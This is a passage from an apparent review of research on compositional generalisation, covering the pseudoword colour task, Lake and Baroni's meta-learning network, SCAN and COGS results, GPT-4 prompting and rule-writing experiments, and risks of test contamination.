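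This works only if the order channel treats "zup" like "dax", although "zup" has never appeared before "fep". Li and colleagues encouraged this by adding random noise to both channels during training and penalising large numbers in them. A channel trained this way tends to keep only the information its task requires, and the order channel's task doesn't require distinguishing one colour word from another.

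The network trained only on the fourteen study examples, with no practice on other grammars. It scored 95.0%, compared with 82.8% for people, on the eight queries that Li and colleagues classed as tests of the held-out primitive. They described this as the first time machines had beaten humans at learning from a few examples.

On all ten queries, however, the network scored 76.0%. That is 7.6 correct answers on average, the same number as 95% of eight, so it must have failed both six-word queries in all five runs. People got 72.5% of those two queries right. Li and colleagues considered them a test of syntax outside the scope of their paper, but they are also the only queries that a learner cannot solve with a template from the study examples. The results on SCAN were similar, with 98.8% on "add jump" and only 20.3% on action sequences longer than those in training.

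### How much the design already contained

Li and colleagues acknowledged building prior knowledge into the network. They designed its two channels on the assumption that every colour in an answer comes from some word in the phrase, and that the other words only affect which colours appear, how often and in what order. That assumption holds for every function word in the gold grammar. The network still has to learn what "fep" does, but unlike an ordinary network, it doesn't also have to learn that words divide up in this way.

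The two channels were not enough by themselves. When Li and colleagues kept both channels but removed the penalties on them, accuracy on "add jump" fell from 98.8% to 14.1%.

Nye and colleagues' solver starts with an even stronger version of the same assumption. In its meta-grammar, a primitive always stands for a single colour, and a function word can only copy and rearrange the outputs of the words around it. The solver therefore cannot store "dax fep" as a single label, and it needs only one example of "fep" where people needed two. The interpreter is also built to apply one rule inside another, so a correct grammar handles phrases of any length without the network having to learn how.

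The researchers also adapted the form of the rules to each domain. For SCAN, they added words that produce no output and a second way of joining words, because the correct grammar needs both.

Even so, the rules are hard to find when only their form is known. On SCAN, Nye and colleagues tested a program that searched through grammars systematically, without a trained network to suggest likely ones. It checked about 1,000 candidates per second for up to three minutes and got 0% of the test commands right. With the network, the full solver scored 100% on all four splits after trying between 1,300 and 3,000 grammars on average, and it used less than 2% of the training examples.

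### Language models as proposers

A general language model can write rules without special training on random grammars. Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, tested this with GPT-4 on 100 versions of the colour task, each with new pseudowords. They called the task MiniSCAN. GPT-4 wrote a grammar, and a parser ran it on the study examples. If any outputs were wrong, GPT-4 received them with the correct ones and revised its grammar, for up to three rounds.

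| Procedure | Queries correct | Problems with all ten queries correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 answers directly | 61.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4 writes one grammar, parser applies it | 77.0% | 46% |
| same, with up to three rounds | 98.2% | 95% |
| same, with five grammars per round | 93.3% | 85% |
| GPT-4 applies the grammars it wrote | 67.6% | 0% |

The last row shows the result that "puzzling" in the title refers to. GPT-4 usually found a correct grammar but often couldn't apply it, and asking it to think step by step didn't help. Someone who saw only its answers might have concluded that it had failed to infer the rules.

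The drop to 0% makes the loss look larger than it is, because a solver that gets each query right 67.6% of the time, independently of the others, would get all ten right in only about 2% of problems. The fall from over 90% to 67.6% of queries is a better measure of how much accuracy GPT-4 lost by applying the rules itself.

GPT-4's prompt also included instructions for writing the rules and giving each one a priority, along with a sample rule for "twice" that is nearly the rule for "fep". Weaker models gained less from this procedure. With the parser applying their rules, Claude 2 scored 41.2%, GPT-3.5 scored 29.3% and Llama 2 scored 0%. Some of these models wrote badly formed rules, so a low score may partly reflect trouble with the notation. All four models date from 2023, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

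A language model can also state a rule and then answer without using it. In *An Incomplete Loop*, Liu, Neubig and Andreas (2024) examined this with a larger colour language of their own, in which "lug" means blue and "bluf" repeats the colour before it twice. They asked models what each word meant and compared the replies with the true grammar. GPT-4 Turbo gave the right meaning of "lug" 87% of the time, while GPT-3.5 gave the right meaning of "bluf" only 15% of the time. In both models, correctly stating a word's meaning had little correlation with correctly translating phrases that contained it.

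*MIRAGE* (2024) suggests one reason for such a mismatch. It found that language models are poor at inferring a rule and applying it, and do better when some examples closely resemble the query. A model that relies on resemblance can answer correctly without the rule, so the grammar it writes is reliable evidence only about answers an interpreter computes from that grammar.

### What a written grammar can show

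Many grammars can produce the same ten correct answers. In the walk-through, the gold grammar and the one in which "fep" can repeat whole phrases agree on all fourteen study examples and all ten queries. Anyone who reads the rules can see the difference, and can confirm it by running both grammars on "dax fep fep". A researcher can test a written grammar on thousands of new phrases with almost no effort, whereas a volunteer gets tired after a few dozen.

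*When Is Program Structure Required?* (Du, 2026) uses this advantage to check the test problems themselves. In these problems, a model has to infer a series of text replacements from examples. One hidden program replaces "ex" with "azw" and then "wa" with "y", which turns "dzexa" into "dzazy". A single rule that replaces "exa" with "azy" does the same. Du ran every possible one-rule program on the examples to find out whether a problem required more than one rule. In an archive of 1,008 problems, 23 had a one-rule solution even though they were generated with two or three rules.

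Du then built 120 pairs of problems that differed in a single example, so that one rule was enough for the first problem but not for the second. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, solved 67 of the first kind and 12 of the second. In 60 of its 67 successes, the program failed on both extra examples that Du had designed to rule out one-rule solutions. In those cases, the model had passed the check with a rule simpler than the hidden one. The experiment covers only small models and text replacement, but the same test would work for any task with a precise rule language, including the colour task.

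*Procedural Refinement by LLM-driven Algorithmic Debugging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) applies the method to a benchmark of harder puzzles, in which a solver must infer how one coloured grid turns into another. Candidate rules are executable programs, and a failed check may point to a mistaken idea about the puzzle, not just a programming error.

Programs can also explain wrong answers. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) searches for programs that reproduce the mistakes of people and models. In one puzzle, the correct rule selects the least common object, but the most frequent wrong answer matched a program that selects the rightmost one. That program fits the first two training examples and fails on the third, as if the solver had stopped checking too early.

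People follow exact rules less closely than these solvers do. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, trained a network to approximate an ideal learner that weighs possible grammars against the study examples. On the original colour task, the network made far fewer mistakes than people. It never made the common human mistake of keeping the colours in their original order on "kiki". After further training on the answers of 166 new volunteers, it predicted the original participants' responses much better, raising the log-likelihood from −466.4 to −343.6.

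## A small network trained on 100,000 invented grammars

Neural networks trained in the ordinary way on the fourteen study examples scored at or near zero on the colour task. Lake and Baroni used an ordinary network but trained it differently. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality (MLC), trains one network on 100,000 small problems, or episodes, each with its own invented language. "Dax" may mean RED in one episode and reverse a phrase in the next, so memorising meanings doesn't help, and the network can do well only by working out each language from the study examples that come with it.

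Lake had already used this kind of training in *Compositional generalization through meta sequence-to-sequence learning* (2019), on a network with an added memory. After training, the network solved several of the SCAN tests. The 2023 version uses a standard transformer instead.

### One episode, step by step

1. A random procedure, the meta-grammar, makes up an interpretation grammar with four primitives and three function words, drawing on eight pseudowords and six colours.
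2. A program applies the grammar to random phrases until it has 24 different phrases with their outputs. Fourteen of them become study examples and ten become queries.
3. The program joins one query and all fourteen study examples into a single string, and does the same for each of the other queries.
4. The network reads a string and predicts the answer to its query, one colour at a time. The training procedure then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the correct colours more probable.
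5. After training, the researchers freeze the weights. At test, the network receives a string from a new language and has to answer without any further adjustment.

Lake and Baroni print one of their training episodes in full. For the query "wif blicket zup", the network receives the string below as one unbroken line, with the query first and the study examples in random order.

```
wif blicket zup | kiki tufa zup → BLUE PURPLE BLUE PURPLE BLUE PURPLE |
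gazzer → YELLOW | wif fep wif → GREEN GREEN |
gazzer tufa kiki → YELLOW PURPLE BLUE | kiki blicket → BLUE BLUE |
tufa fep gazzer → YELLOW PURPLE |
gazzer tufa tufa blicket → YELLOW PURPLE PURPLE YELLOW PURPLE PURPLE |
kiki → BLUE | wif gazzer fep tufa → GREEN PURPLE YELLOW |
gazzer fep gazzer blicket → YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW |
tufa fep kiki → BLUE PURPLE | gazzer fep wif → GREEN YELLOW |
tufa tufa fep wif blicket → PURPLE GREEN PURPLE PURPLE GREEN PURPLE |
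kiki fep tufa → PURPLE BLUE
```

The words have different meanings here than in the gold grammar. "Fep" swaps the colours of the words on either side of it, "blicket" doubles the output of everything before it, and "zup" triples it. The network never sees these rules. The correct answer is six GREENs. To find it, the network has to infer the meaning of "wif" from longer phrases, because "wif" never appears alone. It also has to combine "blicket" with "zup", which no study example does, and it sees only one example of "zup".

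The network has about 1.4 million weights. Qwen3-8B, the small language model in Du's experiment, has more than 5,000 times as many. Lake and Baroni trained their network by going through the 100,000 episodes fifty times.

During training, every study example also served as a query. The answer to such a query is already in the string, so the network only has to find and copy it. Lake and Baroni considered this copying task important for successful training. Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*. They rebuilt the network and trained it from scratch, and it answered 95.2% of new queries correctly in 200 languages that were not in the training set. Without the copying task, accuracy fell to 69% on new queries and from 100% to 72% on the study examples themselves. Finding the right example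 is presumably a first step towards using it in a new combination.

When Willkomm and colleagues left the study examples out of the string, accuracy fell to about 6%, which confirms that the network gets the meanings from the string rather than from its weights. The network can also be too small. A version that represented each symbol with 32 numbers instead of 128 got only 22.1% of new queries right, while going from 128 to 256 added just two percentage points. A recurrent network with the same kind of training reached 87.8%, so the method does not depend on the transformer.

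In many other kinds of meta-learning, a network continues to adjust its weights when it meets a new task. The MLC network's weights are frozen, so it has to learn a new language while processing a single string. Goodale and Mascarenhas would therefore rather call the method a kind of pretraining. They point out that the network has inputs for only eight pseudowords and six colours, so with frozen weights it cannot learn a ninth word. Irie and Lake (2024), in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, see an advantage in keeping the weights fixed. They argue that the best-known alternative finds only good starting weights, whereas a network like this one learns a whole procedure for using examples and often performs better.

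### What the meta-grammar can produce

The network trains on 100,000 grammars, but they all follow the same template. In the table, an argument is the word or phrase that a function word acts on.

| Feature | Training grammars | Gold grammar |
|---|---|---|
| primitives | four, each with its own single colour | the same |
| function words | three | three |
| arguments of a function word | one or two | one for "fep", two for "blicket" and "kiki" |
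| position of a function word | after its one argument or between its two | the same |
| what an argument can be | one primitive, or any phrase | one primitive for "fep" and "blicket", any phrase for "kiki" |
| outputs that a rule strings together | two to eight | three for "fep" and "blicket", two for "kiki" |
| longest phrase | eight words | six words, in the queries |
| longest answer | eight colours | six colours, in the queries |

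In the training grammars, no function word comes before its argument, takes three arguments or ignores one of its arguments. Each grammar has a fixed rule that the colours for a phrase without a function word follow the order of its words, as in "gazzer tufa kiki" above.

Most cases within this template are simple. Willkomm and colleagues report that 60% of the function rules join two outputs and 6.4% join five or more. About three quarters of the training queries apply at most one function word. The longest gold queries apply three, so they fit the template but are harder than most of the training queries.

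Lake and Baroni kept the gold grammar out of the training set, including versions of it with other words and colours. But they excluded only the combination of its three rules, so each rule could still appear in other grammars. By the sampling proportions that Willkomm and colleagues give, a rule that swaps two phrases, as "kiki" does, should appear in roughly one training grammar in ten. The gold language as a whole was therefore new to the network, but its individual rules almost certainly were not, just as they were not new to people.

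### Training on human-like mistakes

Lake and Baroni wanted a network that would also make mistakes like a person's. They trained one variant, "algebraic only", on correct answers. For the main variant, which they simply call MLC, they paired each training query with the correct answer 80% of the time and ran it through an error procedure the other 20% of the time. The error procedure flips a coin between two kinds of mistake:

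- It translates word by word and gives function words an arbitrary colour. "Zup kiki dax" might become YELLOW PINK RED.
- It applies the grammar, but each function word with two arguments has an even chance of getting them the wrong way round. "Zup kiki dax" might then become YELLOW RED instead of RED YELLOW.

The second branch often leaves the arguments unchanged, and some phrases contain no function word with two arguments. In both cases, the error procedure returns the correct answer, so somewhat fewer than 20% of the training answers were wrong.

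The researchers chose the 20% to match people's accuracy on the gold queries, and they modelled the two kinds of mistake on the same people's errors. So if the network is about as accurate as people, that is mostly a sign that the training worked as intended.

A "joint" variant was also trained on the answers of the 29 people who guessed a language without any examples. A "copy only" variant was trained only to copy study examples.

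### Scores on the gold grammar

Lake and Baroni collected answers from the network in two ways. The first takes the most probable colour at each step, and so gives the network's best answer. By this method, their best training run got 100% of the gold queries right, averaged over 100 random assignments of words and colours. But they had picked out that run by how probable it made the correct gold answers, which amounts to choosing it on the test itself. The average over all runs is a better guide to what the training usually produces:

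| Variant | Runs | Gold queries, mean (standard deviation) | 200 other new grammars, mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLC | 10 | 92.9% (8.2) | 95.3% (0.4) |
| algebraic only | 10 | 93.6% (9.0) | 94.7% (2.4) |
| joint | 15 | 96.8% (5.2) | 95.8% (0.4) |

A typical run still did better than people, who averaged 80.7%. The ten MLC runs scored almost the same on the other new grammars but differed considerably on the gold queries, probably because there are only ten gold queries, so a run that consistently fails one loses ten percentage points. Such weaknesses average out across 200 grammars.

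The second way of collecting answers is to sample them, drawing each colour at random in proportion to its probability. Sampling suits a comparison with people, who also give varied answers to the same query. The best MLC run scored 82.4% when sampled. Because it was trained on mistakes, the network assigns some probability to wrong answers, even when the correct answer is the most probable.

| | Network, sampled | People |
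|---|---|---|
| all ten gold queries correct | 82.4% | 80.7% |
| the two six-word queries correct | 77.8% | 72.5% |
| "zup blicket wif kiki dax fep" correct | 69.5% | 70.0% |
| word-by-word errors, as a share of all errors | 56.3% | 24.4% |
| unreversed order, as a share of errors on "kiki" queries | 13.8% | 23.3% |

The network and people had similar accuracies and had difficulty with roughly the same queries (a correlation of 0.79 over the ten queries), but their mix of errors differed. More than half of the network's mistakes were word-by-word translations, compared with about a quarter of people's. Even with so few human errors, chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large, though it could easily explain the difference in unreversed-order errors.

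### Predicting people's answers

A stricter comparison uses the log-likelihood of people's answers, and numbers closer to zero are again better. The "MLC" row in the table covers two networks, one for each task.

| Model | Original task | Guessing a language from nothing |
|---|---|---|
| random colours | −1,926.5 | −1,547.0 |
| MLC, copy only | −1,586.4 | −1,341.4 |
| transformer with ordinary training | −1,264.7 | not tested |
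| gold grammar with arbitrary slips | −538.8 | not tested |
| MLC, algebraic only | −496.9 | −1,218.3 |
| MLC | −358.1 | −693.1 |
| rule-based model with human biases | −357.2 | −1,008.5 |
| MLC, joint | −349.2 | −635.7 |

On the original task, training on mistakes improved the score from −496.9 to −358.1, which makes each of the 217 answers people gave nearly twice as probable on average. Every model also has a lapse rate, an allowance for people choosing symbols at random. In the released code, *Meta-Learning for Compositionality (MLC) for modeling human behavior*, this rate is 10% for the algebraic-only network and 3% for MLC, so MLC leaves less of what people did to be explained by chance.

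MLC predicts people's responses no better than the rule-based model with human biases, which applies the gold grammar and then makes the same kinds of mistake as the error procedure in MLC's training. Lake and Baroni treat any difference under 8 points as a tie, and find this tie natural because both models use the same description of human errors. The tie shows that a network can learn such behaviour from examples, without anyone writing the rules into it. But because the two models predict people equally well, the comparison can't show whether people's minds work more like the network or the list of rules.

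The joint network's lead of 8.9 points over MLC is small, at about 4% more probability per answer. That lead comes from comparing the best runs, and over all runs the difference fell just short of statistical significance. If the lead is real, it is interesting because the extra training data came from other people doing a different task. The joint network gained most on unusual answers, such as those with a colour that no study example used.

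The task of guessing a language from nothing offers better evidence. For this task, Lake and Baroni trained the networks on the answers of 23 or 24 people and scored them on the remaining five or six, repeating this until everyone had been in the test group. To keep its guesses consistent, a network answered the seven phrases one at a time and used its earlier answers as study examples. MLC beat the rule-based model by more than 300 points. The rule-based model contains only the three biases, whereas the network could also learn other habits from the training group. Neither could have learned from the person who gave each letter a colour, since the network receives every word as an indivisible symbol.

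The joint network did much worse on the short ambiguous problems from the remaining human experiment, which it had not been trained on. It followed mutual exclusivity in 98.0% of its answers, compared with 68.2% for people, and unlike them it did not relax the assumption when there were counter-examples or more colours to choose from. The comparison is somewhat unfair, as Lake and Baroni acknowledge, because the network's input didn't include which colours were available. Its training probably also contributed to the gap, because every grammar from the meta-grammar gives each primitive its own colour, so two words for one colour would have been rare.

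After training on the 22 participants' answers, a network followed mutual exclusivity 68.6% of the time and reproduced the effects of counter-examples and extra colours. Lake and Baroni do not count this as prediction, because the network had already seen the answers. They conclude that researchers have to train a network for the kinds of generalisation they want it to make.

### New rules, new words and longer sentences

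Lake and Baroni also tested whether the network could handle rules that had never occurred in training. They found 26 such rules, all with the maximum of eight outputs. One of them was:

⟦*u*₁ fep *u*₂⟧ → ⟦*u*₂⟧ ⟦*u*₂⟧ ⟦*u*₂⟧ ⟦*u*₁⟧ ⟦*u*₂⟧ ⟦*u*₂⟧ ⟦*u*₁⟧ ⟦*u*₂⟧

They built 130 episodes around these rules and asked for the output of each rule with every combination of primitives. The best run of each of the three main variants got over 99% right.

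This shows that the network does not merely recognise rules from a memorised list. But the only composition the queries require is putting new colours into a known pattern. If a study example shows that "dax fep wif" is GREEN GREEN GREEN RED GREEN GREEN RED GREEN, a learner can answer "lug fep zup" by replacing each RED with BLUE and each GREEN with YELLOW. The rules also can't be combined with other function words, because applying one rule fills all eight places in the answer. So the test shows that the network can use new arrangements of one or two arguments, but not that it can handle new kinds of rule.

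Lake and Baroni then applied the method to SCAN and COGS. Both benchmarks have a fixed grammar, so they shuffled word meanings between episodes instead of inventing new grammars. In one SCAN episode "walk" might mean LOOK and in another JUMP, while words such as "twice" and "around" kept their usual meanings. Each episode had ten study examples and two queries, one of which repeated a study example. At test, all words had their original meanings, and for the "add jump" split the study examples always included "jump" on its own.

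COGS needed more preparation, because its vocabulary is much larger. The researchers shuffled meanings within classes of words, such as 406 common nouns and 103 proper nouns, and chose study examples that contained the shuffled words. They also replaced an occasional common noun with a proper noun, so that the network would practise this kind of substitution. The table shows error rates for the same transformer with and without MLC:

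| Test | Ordinary training | MLC |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "add jump" | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| SCAN, "around right" | 51.13% | 0.04% |
| SCAN, "opposite right" | 100% | 0.06% |
| COGS, 18 types of generalisation to new words and uses | 6.08% | 0.87% |

The shuffling partly changes what "add jump" tests. It sometimes turns a training command such as "walk twice" into "jump twice", usually with some other action as the answer. By the time of the test, the network has therefore been trained on "jump" in many combinations and only has to look up the word's current meaning. That is a real skill, and the one MLC aims to teach, but the 2017 networks did not have this training.

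MLC failed every time on SCAN commands with longer outputs than those in training, and on the three types of COGS test that involve new and more complex sentence structures. Shuffling changes what words mean but never makes a command longer or a sentence more deeply nested, so the network was not trained on either. In the colour task, it did handle queries longer than any study example, but their six words and six colours were well within the eight of each seen in training.

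### The condition for success

These results fit a condition that Lake and Baroni state. They distinguish between a query that is new relative to the study examples and an episode that is new relative to the training episodes. "Zup fep" is new in the first sense, because no study example contains it, but its episode is of a familiar kind, with four primitives, three function words and fourteen examples. MLC should succeed in such cases, where the episode is what they call "in-distribution". They do not expect meta-learning alone to be enough when the episode itself is of an unfamiliar kind.

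The condition explains the failures on long SCAN commands and the rigid mutual exclusivity. It is harder to apply in advance, because someone has to decide which differences make an episode unfamiliar. The 26 new rules turned out not to make episodes unfamiliar, although no training grammar contained them. Later re-tests by Goodale and Mascarenhas and by Willkomm and colleagues also found errors on problems that seem well inside the training range.

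### Does this answer Fodor and Pylyshyn?

Lake and Baroni present MLC as a successful answer to the 1988 challenge. Their counterexample is a standard network without symbolic machinery that does as well as people on the same test. They attribute its success to training and to features of the transformer that nobody had in mind in 1988, such as attention and inputs of variable length.

Their second argument is that human thought is not perfectly rule-like. MLC predicts people's answers much better than a model that follows the gold grammar and makes random mistakes, because people's mistakes have patterns. Lake and Baroni conclude that a good model of the mind has to be systematic and also depart from the rules in the ways people do.

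Goodale and Mascarenhas reject both arguments. They think the first misses the point of the challenge, which was to explain systematicity, not just to produce systematic behaviour. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) likewise notes that Lake and Baroni rely on behavioural tests and do not examine the structure of what the network has learned. Goodale and Mascarenhas object to the second argument on the grounds that human mistakes are the wrong standard. Someone might stumble over a sentence about Bill because of a bad experience with a man of that name, but the mistake would not be evidence about their ability to combine words. Imitating such lapses makes a network a better model of human performance but does not bring it closer to explaining the underlying ability.

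MLC's training suggests one kind of explanation for systematicity. When words change their meanings from episode to episode, a network with isolated abilities keeps making errors, and training pushes it towards filling the gaps. The disagreement is partly over whether this is good enough, since it makes systematicity depend on the right practice. A network trained differently could still have the gaps that Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted ruled out.

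### Incentives and practice

Irie and Lake later extended the argument about practice, proposing that networks have failed many classic tests because their training neither rewarded the skill being tested nor let them practise it. For example, a network that learns one task and then another tends to forget the first, and ordinary training rewards it only for the current task. Their remedy has the same form as MLC. Each training episode presents both tasks in turn and then tests the network on both, so forgetting the first counts as an error.

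The proposal might also apply to children, who constantly meet new words and have reason to use them in new combinations immediately. Irie and Lake cite evidence that children get better at learning words as they grow, and that preschool children can combine operations on objects in ways that infants apparently can't. These findings are compatible with either learning through practice or brain maturation. Children don't work through 100,000 artificial grammars, and Irie and Lake know of no successful model that learned from episodes resembling a child's actual surroundings.

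The researchers also acknowledge that someone usually has to design the training episodes, and that a network trained on one kind of problem will probably not transfer the skill to a very different kind. They suggest that larger networks and more varied problems may be necessary.

General language models already have both. Ordinary text often introduces an unfamiliar term and then uses it in a new phrase a few lines later, which gives a model that predicts the next word some incidental practice in learning words and combining them. It is uncertain how much this practice helps, since GPT-4 got at most 58% of the gold queries right in Lake and Baroni's tests.

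## General language models on the colour task

The 58% was the best of several scores. In 2023, Lake and Baroni gave the gold grammar to GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the strongest OpenAI models available to them, and the results depended heavily on the layout of the prompt. Neither model had any special training for the task. Each received plain text in the form below, shown here with the standard words and most of the lines left out:

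```
Here are 14 inputs and their corresponding outputs:
dax -> RED
dax fep -> RED RED RED
...
What are the outputs for each of these inputs?
zup fep -> ?
```

Lake and Baroni put the ten queries together in one prompt or gave each its own prompt. They either shuffled the lines or sorted them from shortest output to longest. Each score is an average over ten runs with different random assignments of words and colours.

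| Model | Queries in each prompt | Order of lines | Correct, mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | all ten | sorted | 58.0% (14.0) |
| GPT-4 | one | sorted | 39.0% (3.2) |
| GPT-4 | all ten | random | 14.0% (19.0) |
| GPT-3.5 | one | sorted | 27% (7.8) |
| GPT-3.5 | one | random | 17% (6.4) |

People averaged 80.7% on the same queries, or 72.0% when no participants were excluded. The 72.0% figure is the fairer comparison because the models' averages include every run, and it is still above GPT-4's best result.

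### Why the order of the lines matters

The fourteen examples contain the same information in any order, so a learner who has worked out the rules should do equally well whatever the order. GPT-4's score fell by 44 percentage points when the examples were in random order.

Part of the explanation may be that when all ten queries appear in order of answer length, their positions reveal something about the answers. For example, the five-word query "lug kiki wif blicket zup" comes just before the four-word query "zup fep kiki lug". Someone translating word by word would give five circles for the first and four for the second, but anyone who notices the sorting knows that the first answer can't be longer. Both answers have four circles. Lake and Baroni call the sorted batch especially generous for this reason.

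The leak can't be the whole explanation, though. A prompt with a single query can't reveal anything through query order, yet GPT-4 scored 39% in that format, well above its 14% on the shuffled batch. GPT-3.5 also received its queries one at a time, and it scored ten points lower when the study examples were in random order. So the order of the study examples seems to matter too. Sorted examples begin with the colour words and end with the longest combinations, which is roughly how people learned the language. Lake and Baroni report no GPT-4 score for single queries with shuffled examples, so it is unclear how much each effect contributed.

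The MLC network is also sensitive to the order of the study examples. Goodale and Mascarenhas gave the algebraic-only version a query of their own, "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep", in 4,320 trials with different words and colours. It was right 46% of the time when the examples always came in the same order, and 64% when the order was random.

How much GPT-4's scores varied from run to run also depended on the prompt layout. With single queries, changing the words made almost no difference. The published mean and standard deviation are possible only if nine of the ten runs got four queries right and the tenth got three. In the shuffled batch, by the same arithmetic, at least four runs got nothing right and at least one got 40% or more. An experimenter who tried only single queries would have seen very consistent scores and not known that another layout would raise them by 19 points. The 58%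 also somewhat overstates GPT-4's performance, because Lake and Baroni found the best format by comparing scores on the test queries themselves. Each of these numbers measures GPT-4 with one particular prompt, so a claim about the model in general would have to take the whole range into account.

Lake and Baroni also gave GPT-4 practice by putting five complete episodes from MLC's training set, with answers, before the real problem. The best score with this practice was 33.0%, so it didn't help and may have hurt. Five episodes is far fewer than the 100,000 MLC trained on. The practice may also have confused GPT-4, because the same words had other meanings in those episodes. In the prompt that Lake and Baroni print, "kiki" means BLUE in a practice episode but reverses phrases in the real problem. They did not test whether these conflicting meanings affected the score.

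### Later tests

Qiu and colleagues, also in 2023, reported that GPT-4 scored 61.7% when it answered directly. Their prompts had one query each, the same format in which Lake and Baroni measured 39.0% for GPT-4. The two tests had the same hidden rules but different pseudowords, and the prompt wording and version of GPT-4 may also have differed, so the cause of the 23-point gap is unclear. Other models of the time scored much lower when they answered directly, with Claude 2 at 23.4%, GPT-3.5 at 14.3% and Llama 2 at 6.8%.

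In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 on a close copy of the task. This appears to be the most recent such test of general language models. A literature search in December 2026 found no published scores for models released in 2025 or 2026, either on the gold grammar or on freshly sampled grammars of the same kind. It found none for reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. The search was not exhaustive, so such scores may exist.

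Researchers still use the old numbers. *Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency* (2025) tested the newer GPT-4o on other tasks but took its colour-task results from Qiu and colleagues. Goodale and Mascarenhas, writing in June 2026, still cite GPT-4's 58% as evidence that training on a broad range of text does not produce the skill. That score was reasonable evidence about GPT-4, but it doesn't support conclusions about current models, which are several generations newer and often work differently. *Compositional-ARC* (2025) treats it as an open question whether language models are as systematic as people.

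Lake and Baroni thought that later models or better prompts might improve performance. They believed this would not devalue their result, since a small network trained for a single skill makes it easier to see what that skill requires.

### Reasoning before answering

GPT-4 had little room to reason in writing in the 2023 test, because Lake and Baroni capped its replies at 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) for a batch of ten queries and at 32 for a single query. The correct answers to the ten queries alone contain 37 colour words.

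A network that answers in one pass, as MLC's does, has a fixed amount of computation for each colour and cannot write down a rule. A reasoning model can write down a guess, check it against the study examples and revise it, without a parser. For example, if it first assumes that "kiki" keeps its two sides in order, it gets RED BLUE for "dax kiki lug". The study example shows BLUE RED, so the model can switch to a rule that reverses the two sides before it answers any query.

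*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* links some of MLC's errors to the lack of such a step. In one validation episode, "fep" doubled whatever came before it and "gazzer" tripled it. The network often treated "fep" as tripling too, and only 41% of its answers were right. The only study example with "fep" applied "gazzer" and then "fep" to a single colour word and gave six circles, whereas tripling twice would have given nine. A solver that checked its rule against this example would have found the mistake. The paper argues that systems need to extract, check and correct their rules repeatedly. It cites reasoning models as progress towards this, although it did not test any.

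Checking rules helps only if the model can apply them accurately. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4 propose rules, apply them to the study examples itself and revise them using its own feedback. It then got 46.3% of the queries right, fewer than when it answered directly and about half as many as when a parser applied the rules. Reasoning models may apply rules far more reliably than GPT-4 did, but that needs a new test.

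A model's answers also don't always depend on having the right rules. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 Turbo translated phrases better when it worked from its own guesses at the word meanings than when it had the true grammar, even though some of its guesses were wrong.

It would be fair to compare the volunteers in the original experiment with a model that checks its guesses, because the volunteers could check theirs against the examples on their screens. In this respect, a reasoning model is closer to a volunteer than a one-pass network is. However, the volunteers also had feedback during the study phase, which the language models lacked.

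The model has an advantage over people because its intermediate results stay in the text, whereas a person working on "zup blicket wif kiki dax fep" may have to remember YELLOW GREEN YELLOW while working out the other half. A comparison of how well people and models infer rules should therefore let people take notes.

### A grammar that anyone can look up

Another problem with a new test on the gold grammar is that the answers have been public for years. *Learning Symbolic Rules for Reasoning in Quasi-Natural Language* (2021) prints all fourteen study examples and all ten queries with their answers, in the standard word assignment. Lake and Baroni's prompts are public too. A model's training data may include these pages, in which case the model could answer "zup fep" from memory.

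Some of the words have also acquired meanings. In psychology experiments on how children learn about causes, a "blicket" is an object that sets off a special machine. Qiu and colleagues gave GPT-4 a separate task about such objects. A pretrained model may therefore associate "blicket" with a kind of object, which could mislead it when the colour task uses the word to mean surrounding one colour with another.

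Assigning new words prevents a model from repeating the published answers, but it does not hide the rules. With nine pseudowords and six colours, the human experiment allowed about 65 million assignments, all with the same rules. Goodale and Mascarenhas call these shared rules a "grammar blueprint".

Suppose a model has learned from published papers that this puzzle has one word for repeating a colour three times, one for surrounding and one for reversing. In one of Qiu and colleagues' problems, "siun" is BLUE and "siun mcneilt" is BLUE BLUE BLUE. The model can recognise from that single example which of the three familiar rules "mcneilt" stands for, instead of inferring a new one. It could also know that the reversal applies last, without needing evidence from the examples. The prompt would look new, but the model could skip most of the inference that the task is supposed to test.

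Qiu and colleagues' test is open to this objection because it reused the published rules, although they avoided English words partly because of possible contamination. They acknowledge that nobody can exclude prior knowledge without inspecting the training text. Their results show little sign of recall. GPT-4's first attempt at a grammar solved fewer than half of the problems completely, which would be odd if it were recalling the rules. It also did better with new words than it had with the published ones in Lake and Baroni's test. But this evidence is weak and applies only to GPT-4. Newer models may have been trained on many more papers about the task.

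Liu and colleagues wrote their own language, partly to reduce memorisation of the original words, but their examples still include "lug", "dax" and "zup". "Dax" has a new meaning, while "lug" means blue and "zup" means yellow, as in the published version.

Freshly sampled grammars offer better protection. If the rules are randomly generated after a model's training ends, the model can't have seen the answers to that particular problem and has to work out from the examples which rules apply.

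Comparing a language model's scores on the gold grammar and on other grammars of the same type could help to detect leakage. MLC's networks did about equally well on the gold grammar and on 200 others, so the gold grammar does not seem unusually easy for its type. If a language model did far better on the gold grammar than on the others, prior exposure would be a likely explanation.

A newly sampled grammar may still consist of familiar rules. Willkomm and colleagues examined the 200 grammars that Lake and Baroni used for validation and found that 178 had a combination of three rule forms that also occurred in the training set. Another 21 combined known forms in a new way, and only one contained a form absent from training. Lake and Baroni's code is public, so a language model could also have learned what kinds of rule to expect. Sampling new grammars from the same meta-grammar therefore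 protects against memorised answers, but much less against familiarity with the types of rule.

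## The same problem in familiar and in invented words

Using newly sampled grammars prevents a model from reproducing published answers, but it doesn't measure how much familiar words help the model solve an ordinary problem. A more direct test is to give the model the same problem twice, once in familiar words and once in invented ones, and compare the scores.

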